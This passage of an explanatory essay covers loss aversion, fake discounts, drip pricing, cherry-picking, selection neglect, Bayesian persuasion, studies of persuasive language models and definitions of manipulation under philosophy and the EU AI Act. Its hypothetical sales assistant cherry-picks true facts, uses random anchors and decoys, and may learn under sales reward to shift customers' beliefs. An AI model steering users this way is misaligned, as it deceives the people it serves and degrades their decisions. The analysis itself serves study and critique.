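Textbooks still quote the 1992 figure of 2.25, but later syntheses give lower ones. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Few study features were strongly related to the size of the estimate. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this result with two earlier syntheses, by Neumann and Böckenholt and by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart. The last column of the table shows what each λ implies for the extra $20 that Fast costs, if the exponent stays at 0.88.

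| Source | Evidence | λ | Value of losing $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 25 students | 2.25 | −31 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | 150 articles from several disciplines | 1.955 | −27 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, 2014 | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model | −21 or −24 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018 | 17 studies of lotteries | 1.31 | −18 |

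All the averages are above 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same. But they do not show that nearly everyone is loss-averse. Earlier studies, mostly of students, classed 70–90% of participants as loss-averse. In three representative surveys with real payments, covering 3,000 Americans, about half were willing to accept gambles that could end in a loss and would lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may help explain why experiments at universities found so much of it.

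David Gal and Derek Rucker argue more broadly in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that loss aversion is not a general principle, because losses can weigh more than gains, the same or less. They say much of the classic evidence doesn't separate loss aversion from a preference for inaction. A person who refuses to sell a mug avoids a loss but also avoids doing anything, so either could explain the refusal.

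Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from 17,720 people in five samples. They found loss aversion in all five, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the thing at stake. Their results support part of Gal and Rucker's point, that the size of the effect depends on the person and the subject. Inaction is also a poor explanation for the two problems with the $70 difference, because the students were matching one gamble with another and neither gamble meant doing nothing.

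In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart raised a different worry, about how researchers measure λ. They asked people to accept or reject gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss, and varied the range of amounts. People appeared loss-averse when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. They appeared to weigh gains and losses about equally when the ranges were equal, and to weigh gains more when losses had the wider range. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. A $15 loss ranks near the top of losses up to $20, while a $15 gain ranks in the lower half of gains up to $40. Many studies of loss aversion offer larger gains than losses, which could inflate their estimates.

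Quentin André and Bart de Langhe disputed this in 2021. Changing the ranges also changed which gambles each group saw, so the groups' estimates of λ were based on different gambles. When André and de Langhe compared only the gambles that all groups had seen, the pattern disappeared. Their criticism removes the evidence that loss aversion can reverse, but it also shows that λ depends on which gambles go into the estimate, which is a problem for using one value for everybody.

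Outside the laboratory, the effects of loss framing can be small, and a λ of 2 does not mean that a loss frame doubles anyone's effort or spending. The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion* describes a factory where managers presented a bonus as something workers would lose if they missed a target. Productivity rose by about 1% more than under an ordinary bonus, and the effect lasted throughout the study. A similar scheme for teachers, who received money in advance and had to return it if their pupils did badly, worked in one school year and failed in the next.

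### False former prices

A crossed-out price gives customers a reference point, so a seller can make a price look like a saving by inventing a higher "original" one. In *Fake Discounts Drive Real Revenues in Retail* (2018), Donald Ngwe studied an outlet chain whose goods had never sold at their displayed original prices. He estimated that adding a dollar to the original price raised the chance of a sale about as much as cutting the real price by 77 cents. The estimate comes from sales records rather than a randomised trial, so its accuracy depends on how well the analysis allowed for differences between products.

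In 2012 the American department store JCPenney replaced most of its coupons and constant sales with steady lower prices. Its revenue fell by about a quarter that year, and it went back to discounts. The company was also changing its shops and brands at the time, so the fall cannot be blamed on pricing alone. But the case suggests why an honest seller may hesitate to drop inflated reference prices while competitors keep theirs.

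We cannot tell from these sales whether the false price raises the customer's estimate of what the product is worth, makes the purchase feel like a gain, or both. The legal rules apply in any of these cases. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guides, a former price is genuine if the seller openly offered the product at that price for a reasonably substantial period. European Union rules generally require a seller who announces a reduction to show the lowest price of the previous 30 days. If Fast has cost $50 all year, "was $80" would fail both tests.

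### Discounts, surcharges and late fees

A broadband provider that charges $5 more for paying by card can call the difference a card surcharge or a discount for paying another way. Using the 1992 estimates, a $5 surcharge has a subjective value of about −9, while missing a $5 discount means forgoing a value of about 4. Tversky and Kahneman report that when American legislators debated letting shops pass on card costs, the credit-card industry's representatives asked for the label "cash discount", which makes the higher price seem normal.

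In a 2018 study of shoppers in the Washington area, Tatiana Homonoff found that a 5-cent tax on disposable bags cut the share of customers who used them by more than 40 percentage points. A 5-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect, although the financial incentive was the same. Loss aversion could explain the difference, but a tax also signals that the government disapproves of disposable bags, and customers may notice a charge more readily than a bonus.

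Drip pricing means advertising a low price and revealing compulsory fees later in the purchase. Suppose Fast appears to cost $50 until the last page adds a compulsory $12 router rental. Prospect theory alone does not predict that this will work. The extra $12 is a loss compared with the price the customer expected, with a value of about −20, and it could drive them away. But by then the customer may think of Fast as theirs, so abandoning it would also feel like a loss, and a new search would take time.

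The best evidence comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website, which randomly assigned customers to see fees either from the start or only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Tom Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues, 2021) reports that customers who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase. They also chose better seats, which accounted for at least 28% of the difference in revenue. The choice of seats is hard to attribute to a reluctance to abandon a purchase, because people made it before they saw the fees, while comparing prices that left them out. Even experienced users spent more, so knowing that fees exist is not enough protection.

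Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term accommodation to show the total price, including compulsory fees, up front. The rule does not cover broadband, but a customer can get much the same protection by asking for the full yearly cost of each plan before comparing them. For the Fast plan with the router, that cost is $744 rather than $600.

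## Cherry-picking of true facts

Cherry-picking means stating true, favourable facts and omitting unfavourable ones, so a fact-checker has no false statement to correct. For example, an assistant set up by a provider to sell its Fast plan could tell a customer that the plan is three times as fast as Basic, but not mention that the plan ties them in for two years.

### Lies, paltering and honest summaries

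A cherry-picker can mislead people without saying anything false. Psychologists use the term paltering for misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively leaving out relevant information.

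Suppose Fast slows down badly in the evening. A salesperson who denies this to a customer is lying by commission, and one who doesn't mention it is lying by omission. If the customer asks about evening speeds and the salesperson replies "our last test measured 300 Mbps", without adding that the test was at 4 a.m., the salesperson is paltering.

Cherry-picking and paltering overlap, but each can occur without the other. The salesperson in the example palters with a single fact. A defence lawyer picks only the evidence that helps the client, but everyone in court expects this, so the lawyer needn't mislead anyone. They also differ in intent. Todd Rogers explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that a person who palters "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". An enthusiastic customer who remembers only Fast's good points can cherry-pick without knowing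 it.

Rogers also says that paltering has the same effect as lying but lets people feel less deceptive. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) reported in an earlier version of *Artful Paltering* that it can help negotiators claim value. Time reports that the research had more than 1,750 participants in total and that over half the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. The definition of paltering doesn't depend on the data, but these findings need some caution because Harvard concluded in 2023 that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. *Living #49* from Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors trace where their data came from, covers the paltering paper.

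Honest summaries also leave things out. A broadband contract may run to 20 pages, and a customer who asks for a summary wants five lines. An honest summariser keeps the facts that matter most to the decision, whichever plan they favour, whereas a cherry-picker keeps the facts that favour one plan. One test is to put the missing facts back. If they would change many readers' minds, nearly always in the same direction, the summary was one-sided. Only someone who knows the missing facts can apply this test, so a reader can rarely detect cherry-picking from the text alone. The test doesn't depend on intent, so it can also reveal omissions that nobody asked an AI summariser to make.

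### What three good reviews are worth

Suppose a broadband service is equally likely to be good or bad. Reviews are positive 80% of the time if the service is good and 50% of the time if it is bad. An assistant shows a customer three positive reviews.

If the assistant drew the three at random, each one multiplies the odds that the service is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Three of them raise the odds from 1 to 1 to about 4.1 to 1:

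P(good) = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.5³) = 0.512 / 0.637 ≈ 80%

Now suppose the provider has ten reviews and always shows three positive ones if it can find them. The customer then learns only that at least three of the ten were positive. This would happen 99.99% of the time with a good service, but also 94.5% of the time with a bad one:

P(good) = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.945) ≈ 51%

The customer reads the same three reviews in both cases, but they are almost worthless in the second. Their value falls quickly as the provider has more reviews to choose from.

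| Reviews the provider chose from | Chance of finding three positive ones if the service is bad | Correct probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 51% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 50% |

A customer prone to selection neglect will believe the figure is 80% in every row. To correct the error, the customer would need information that isn't in the reviews, namely how many reviews there were in total and how the provider chose which ones to show.

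Depending on the display rule, good reviews can even make a service look worse. If the provider has ten reviews and shows every positive one, a customer who sees only three can infer that the other seven were negative. The probability that the service is good is then below 1%.

### Why sellers should reveal everything

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate articles in 1981 that a sceptical audience can defeat cherry-picking. If buyers treat silence as bad news, sellers should reveal everything they know.

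Suppose each broadband provider knows its own reliability score, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It can publish the score with proof or stay silent, and customers pay more for a service they believe is more reliable. If every provider stayed silent, customers would assume the average of 3, so providers with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that a silent provider had a 1, 2 or 3. They would assume 2, so providers with a 3 would publish too. The assumed score would then fall to 1.5, and providers with a 2 would publish as well. Only providers with a 1 would gain nothing by publishing, so customers could infer that any silent provider had a 1.

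Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a law or honest participants, as long as nobody can fake a score, but it also requires several other conditions that often don't hold.

Customers must know that the provider has the information. Suppose half of all providers have never measured their reliability, and customers cannot tell which. Out of every 100 providers, 50 are silent because they have no score, and their true reliability averages 3. If the 20 providers who know they have a 1 or 2 also stay silent, the average among all silent providers is

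(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 ≈ 2.6

This is better than a 1 or a 2, so the 20 providers with poor scores do best by withholding their scores, which leaves customers unable to distinguish them from providers that have none. Unravelling stops there even if customers reason perfectly.

Publishing must also cost little, and customers must be able to verify what they read and agree about what counts as good. A two-year contract is bad news for a student and good news for someone who fears a price rise, so when a seller doesn't mention contract length, there is no single worst case for customers to assume. Finally, customers have to notice that something is missing, which is easy when there is a blank space beside "reliability score" but harder in a conversation, where nothing marks the omission.

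Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested whether people are sceptical enough of withheld information to cause unravelling, in which senders disclose even unfavourable information because receivers would otherwise assume the worst. In a simple game, one player had private information and could disclose it to another player or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld information accordingly.

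Receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, and broadband customers rarely get any. Someone who changes provider every few years has few chances to learn what a provider's silence means, and may blame a slow connection on bad luck.

### Facts that never come to mind

In the disclosure game, people had to interpret another player's motives. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the motives and still found selection neglect. People at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three of these.

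Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could therefore work out that any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. In one task, such a person saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. These are the two obvious ways to form an estimate:

Visible numbers only: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130

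With 70 for each hidden number: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The comparison group had the same information, but their screens also displayed the two 70s. Their median answer was 110, which is correct, while the median among people who had to remember the hidden numbers was 120.

Enke scores each answer on a scale where 0 is the rational estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Hiding the numbers raised the score by about 0.4 to 0.6. Roughly half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers, so the average doesn't show that a typical person makes half the correction. If customers divide in the same way over the three reviews picked from ten, some will believe 51% and others 80%. A seller whose customers buy only when they are at least 75% sure would win over those who believe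 80% and lose no sales to the rest, who wouldn't have bought anyway.

People might neglect selection because correcting for it is hard, or because they never think of the missing facts. Enke's further experiments mostly support the second explanation. When the computer hid numbers at random, there was no bias to correct, yet many people still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Neglect fell when the visible numbers were simpler or fewer, even though working out a hidden number was just as easy as before. A short on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half.

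Practice didn't reduce neglect in a group that did six earlier tasks and learned the correct answer and their potential earnings after each round. This result may differ from Jin and colleagues' because of the amount or kind of feedback, since people who see the correct answer learn that their estimate was wrong but not why.

Cherry-picking could mislead shoppers more or less than it misleads people doing a numbers task on a laboratory screen. Customers may be more suspicious of a salesperson than of a computer with nothing to sell. But unlike the lab participants, they don't get an explanation of the selection rule or a quiz to check that they understood it.

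### How evidence can persuade a rational judge

Selective evidence can also influence someone who makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone.

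The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. He does better with a less precise one. It always incriminates guilty defendants, clears innocent defendants with probability 4/7, and incriminates the other innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

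| Outcome of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

After an incriminating result, guilt is exactly as likely as innocence, and the judge in the model is assumed to convict in a tie. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

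The judge has reasoned correctly. Her beliefs average out to the 30% probability of guilt she started with, as they must. She believes the probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs that meets this condition Bayes plausible, and prove that a sender can produce any such set with a suitable investigation. But the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

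The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. Evidence that lowers her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to zero does him no harm, since she was going to acquit anyway, and evidence that raises it to 50% wins a conviction. If she could set a sentence of ten years multiplied by the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be three years under any investigation. A broadband customer also faces a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the customer thinks a service is equally likely to be good or bad and will sign up only if at least 80% sure it is good. The provider could commission a test that every good service passes and a quarter of bad services also pass. A pass would then mean an 80% chance that the service is good, and 62.5% of services would pass, although only half are good.

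Bayesian persuasion differs from ordinary cherry-picking in when the selection happens. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor commits to a test before he knows the result and cannot hide or distort it afterwards, whereas a cherry-picker sees the results before deciding which to show. Their assumption fits a company that must publish a trial it registered in advance better than one that chooses which of its reviews to show. The example still matters for remedies, because curing selection neglect would not stop people from influencing choices by deciding what evidence to collect.

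### Language models that argue with facts

Language models can produce facts faster than any salesperson, and these facts seem to be what makes the models persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told each model to argue for a particular side. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

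The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more, and no other instruction did as well. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked worse than the basic instruction. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point.

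Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations to see whether the number of facts mattered. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75% for models whose final training was done by their developers.

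The researchers randomised the instructions, not the facts, so these figures don't prove that one more fact in a conversation moves a person by 0.3 points. A model told to use evidence may also sound more expert or write longer replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

More facts also meant more errors. Overall, a second language model with web access rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models received the instruction to use facts:

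| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, and 16% were inaccurate. A person in one of these 500 conversations therefore saw six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

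The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. If false claims don't add to persuasion, a more accurate model could be just as persuasive, and a reader who checked its claims would find less to object to.

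### Density is not selection

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many factual claims the models made and whether each was true, but not which true facts the models left out. Every model was instructed to argue for one side, so probably all the persuasive conversations were one-sided to some degree. The number of claims varied, but selection was a background condition, so the experiments provide evidence about claim density and almost none about cherry-picking.

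Accuracy scores don't measure whether an assistant has left out relevant facts. Suppose an assistant knows six good reasons to choose one option, Fast, and six equally good reasons to choose another, Basic. If it mentions only the six for Fast, it scores 100% for accuracy. If it lists all twelve and gets one wrong, it scores 92%, although its user is much better informed.

A test of selection would keep the number of true facts constant and vary how many favour each side. If ten facts for one side persuade people much more than seven for it and three against, leaving out the opposing facts matters. The test would also need a balanced summary as a benchmark, because one-sided facts should persuade even a rational person who has no other information. Only a shift in opinion larger than the full set of facts justifies would count as selection neglect.

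*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), compared people who talked to a model with people who read information cards. The model argued for one option, and the researchers had also chosen the cards to favour one option. The comparison can therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself, so the gap remains.

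Enke's results still suggest that dense replies and selective facts reinforce each other. People were more likely to forget the hidden numbers when they were busy with the visible ones. Someone working through 20 claims about Fast has little attention left for what the assistant hasn't mentioned about Basic. No experiment covered here has tested this in a conversation.

Reminding people to think about missing facts halved their neglect of those facts in the laboratory. A broadband customer can apply this by asking the assistant for the best reasons to choose Basic. If the provider controls the assistant, the answer may still be half-hearted, like the flat descriptions some shopping assistants gave of unsponsored products. A safer approach is to write down a few questions before the conversation, such as the price after the first year, the length of the contract and the speed at 8 p.m., and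 ask them about both plans. The customer can then see which questions the assistant hasn't answered, and the disclosure argument depends on customers noticing such gaps.

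## When using these effects is manipulation

Unlike "steering", "manipulation" is usually a term of criticism. Philosophers have no agreed definition of it, so it helps to try the main ones on the same cases. These five use one effect each:

- An employer enrols new staff in a pension and tells them plainly that it has done so, why, and how to leave.
- An assistant asks a broadband customer whether they expect to pay more or less than $90 a month. The $90 came from a random number generator, which the assistant doesn't mention.
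- A broadband company lists the Plus plan only to make Fast look better, and hopes nobody buys it.
- An assistant that seems neutral gives six true reasons to choose Fast and leaves out six equally good ones for Basic.
- A clinic tells patients what they could lose by skipping a screening test, because it expects this to work better than describing the benefits. The test is useful for these patients.

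The research on goal framing gives the clinic little reason to expect success, but people can try to manipulate others and fail.

### Influence that bypasses reason

One common idea is that manipulation changes what people do without engaging their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it covers only influences like the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a product without any thought. It would exclude even guilt trips, as well as all five cases here, because none of the five bypasses thought entirely.

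Under a looser version, any non-rational influence is manipulation. The random anchor and the decoy qualify because neither gives the customer a reason to prefer Fast. The loss frame also qualifies, as does the pension default to the extent that people stay enrolled out of inertia. But this version also covers dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulation. It excludes the one-sided list, which works by giving people true and relevant reasons.

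The philosopher Moti Gorin deals with the list better by describing manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the person's reasoning works normally. The assistant would have praised Basic if the company earned more from it, so its advice does not depend on which plan suits the customer. One way to check this would be to swap the profit margins and see whether the advice changes. Gorin still needs to specify which reasons matter, since a choice can be prudent but selfish, or sensible given what a person knows but wrong given the facts.

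### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller wording of this definition, in which the manipulator also acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions.

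On this view, the anchor and the decoy are manipulation because the customer sees the $90 and the Plus plan but not why they are there. The disclosed pension default is not manipulation. The one-sided list is manipulation when it comes from a seemingly neutral assistant, but this is less clear when it comes from a salesperson whom everyone expects to favour Fast.

The clinic's letter shows that the definition must say what has to be hidden. Patients know that the clinic wants them to take the test, but they probably don't know why it chose those words. If a hidden psychological mechanism is enough, most advertisements and health warnings are manipulation, since few people know how they work. If the purpose has to be hidden, the letter is not manipulation but the decoy still is.

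Nagging and peer pressure are harder for this view to explain, because they happen openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That leaves out a parent who recognises the pressure, could resist it, and gives in. The view that manipulation must be hidden is nevertheless current in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

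### Faulty mental states

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this "trickery" view the most influential account but rejects it.

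On this view, the random anchor is manipulation because it makes the customer overestimate the usual price. The decoy is too, because it draws attention to the gap between Fast and Plus, which is irrelevant to someone choosing between Fast and Basic. The list also counts, because it creates a false belief about which plan is better overall. The clinic's letter is manipulation only if it makes patients more afraid than the risk warrants. The pension default is not manipulation unless the employer knows that staff will wrongly assume the default contribution is enough to retire on.

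Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle uses the influencer's own, so a salesperson who believes that Fast is best for everyone does not manipulate customers by saying so, even if the belief is wrong. Others use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a language model because nobody has to establish what the model believes.

The trickery view also leaves out pressure. A long cancellation process, like the one at issue in the Amazon case, can wear members down without giving them any false beliefs. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

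### The definition used at Google DeepMind

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by what an AI system's output is likely to do. The output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information.
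3. It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

The definition does not require intent, concealment or a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which is damage to the person's decision-making, from outcome harm, which is harm that happens afterwards. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, good arguments may persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child they don't know is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always involves some process harm, though other moral considerations can outweigh that harm.

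El-Sayed and colleagues class anchoring, defaults, decoys, reference points and cherry-picking as ways of altering the choice environment. They rate the risk of harm from these methods as intermediate, below deception and threats but above personalisation, though they describe the ranking as inexact. Not every default is manipulative, since any conversation has to structure information somehow, but they object to structures that, for example, use a bias to distract people from the most relevant facts.

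The hard cases depend on the third condition, which has no threshold. A letter that uses loss aversion to make a patient think seriously about a test could improve their decision.

| Case | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed pension default | Partly, through inertia | No | Usually not | Unclear |
| Random anchor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
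| Decoy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided list | No | Yes, if the assistant seems neutral | Yes | Yes, if a misleading selection counts as misrepresentation |
| Loss frame for a useful test | Yes | Depends on what must be hidden | Only if the fear exceeds the risk | Unclear |

The four definitions agree about the anchor and the decoy but disagree most about the clinic's letter. The usefulness of the test does not settle whether the letter is manipulative, because all four definitions concern how an influence works. A good result might justify manipulating someone, but it would still be manipulation. Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery view is an exception. It requires that the influence typically works against the person's interests, so the clinic's letter would probably not count as manipulation.

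Google DeepMind's later work makes it less certain whether defaults and decoys count as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues build on the 2024 definition but describe manipulation as *deliberately* subverting a person's reasoning, which makes intent part of the definition again. They also treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. A decoy that an assistant adds to a list could be manipulation under the 2024 paper and a nudge under the later one.

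### The argument from unavoidability

Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately framing a choice can't be manipulative, because nobody can present a choice without some framing, order and default. For example, a doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and a doctor who gives both still has to give one first.

It is largely true that some default and some order must exist, but this is not true of the other effects. The broadband company can leave out Plus, and the assistant can leave out the $90. An order form can use active choice by starting with both boxes empty. Something must still happen to people who never answer, such as getting no broadband, so active choice does not remove defaults entirely, but it can replace many of the commercially important ones. Cherry-picking is a less simple case, because even an honest summary omits something.

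One plan has to come first, but it doesn't have to be Fast, so the company can avoid steering customers towards Fast. Suppose customers are otherwise evenly split between the two plans, and whichever comes first gets 54% of the choices. If the company always lists Fast first, 540 of every 1,000 customers choose it. If it randomises the order, Fast gets 54% of one half and 46% of the other, or 500 customers. The order influences individual customers just as strongly in both designs, but the company sells 40 more Fast plans when the order always favours Fast.

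Deliberately using an effect on people may be wrong even when the effect is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who is travelling to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse him for using the bumping to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

The argument does show that nobody manipulates people merely by having an order or a default. The reason for choosing a particular one still needs defending. The employer can explain in the enrolment letter that it chose its default because most staff want to save but never get round to it. A company that lists Fast first because Fast earns more would be less willing to state that reason above the list.

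### What counts as intent in an AI system

Several of these definitions require the manipulator to intend to influence someone. They are hard to apply to language models, which may learn to steer people without anyone having planned it. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise sales of Fast. The assistant's words affect what the customer thinks is a normal price, which affects whether they buy it, which affects the reward. Because this path to the reward runs through the customer's beliefs, the assistant has an incentive to change those beliefs, though it may not have learned to do so.

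Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as an action that a system tries at random during training, and doesn't claim that the system has a mind. One stricter test, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system had alternatives and that its action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world. Researchers cannot directly observe either of these in a language model.

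A behavioural test may be more practical. Kenton and colleagues roughly define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Researchers could therefore change the sales environment so that high opening numbers put customers off, and let the assistant learn from the results. If it keeps using "$90", it may only be repeating a pattern from its training data. If it switches to whichever number sells Fast, it seems to be aiming at sales.

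Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they were aware is unreliable, because they misunderstand how systems work and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For the broadband customer, the comparison could be with no assistant, a rival's assistant, or the same assistant listing the plans in random order, and each may give a different answer.

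Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they do not offer a final definition. A definition that leaves out intent will include accidental influence, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

It also matters whose intent is in question. The developer trains the model, the operator (here, the broadband company) sets it up for customers, and the model writes the replies.

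| What happened | Developer | Operator | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator tells the assistant to open with a high number | Need not intend it | Intends the aim and the method | Follows an instruction |
| The operator asks only for more Fast sales, and the assistant starts using high numbers | Need not intend it | Intends the aim but not the method | May be planning |
| Training on user ratings teaches the model to open with high numbers | Intends good ratings but not the method | Intends neither | May be aiming at good ratings |
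| An irrelevant number appears by chance | No intent | No intent | No intent |

Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to intend an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that demands more Fast sales without specifying how, and never reads the conversations, would fit that description. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers remain responsible for making a system safe even if it is described as having intent.

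### How EU law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so it can apply to both developers and operators. A regulator must also establish every other element of the ban.

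For the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply, a system must use subliminal techniques or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A visible "$90" is not subliminal, so the case would depend on the meaning of "purposefully", which the Act does not define. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about the draft, proposes that it mean a systematic pattern that serves an outcome, rather than chance. Under that reading, a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a human does.

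The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The effect alone is enough, so a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. Under the Act's preamble, neither the developer nor the operator needs to have intended significant harm. But the word "purposefully" still applies, so an accidental anchor probably falls outside the ban however well it works.

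The distortion must result from the technique appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. Experiments can show such a change in decisions more easily for a group than for one customer. If an anchor raises the share who choose Fast from 40% to 50%, at least 10 in every 100 customers chose differently because of it, but nobody can tell which ones. The Act helps here by covering the behaviour of groups as well as individuals.

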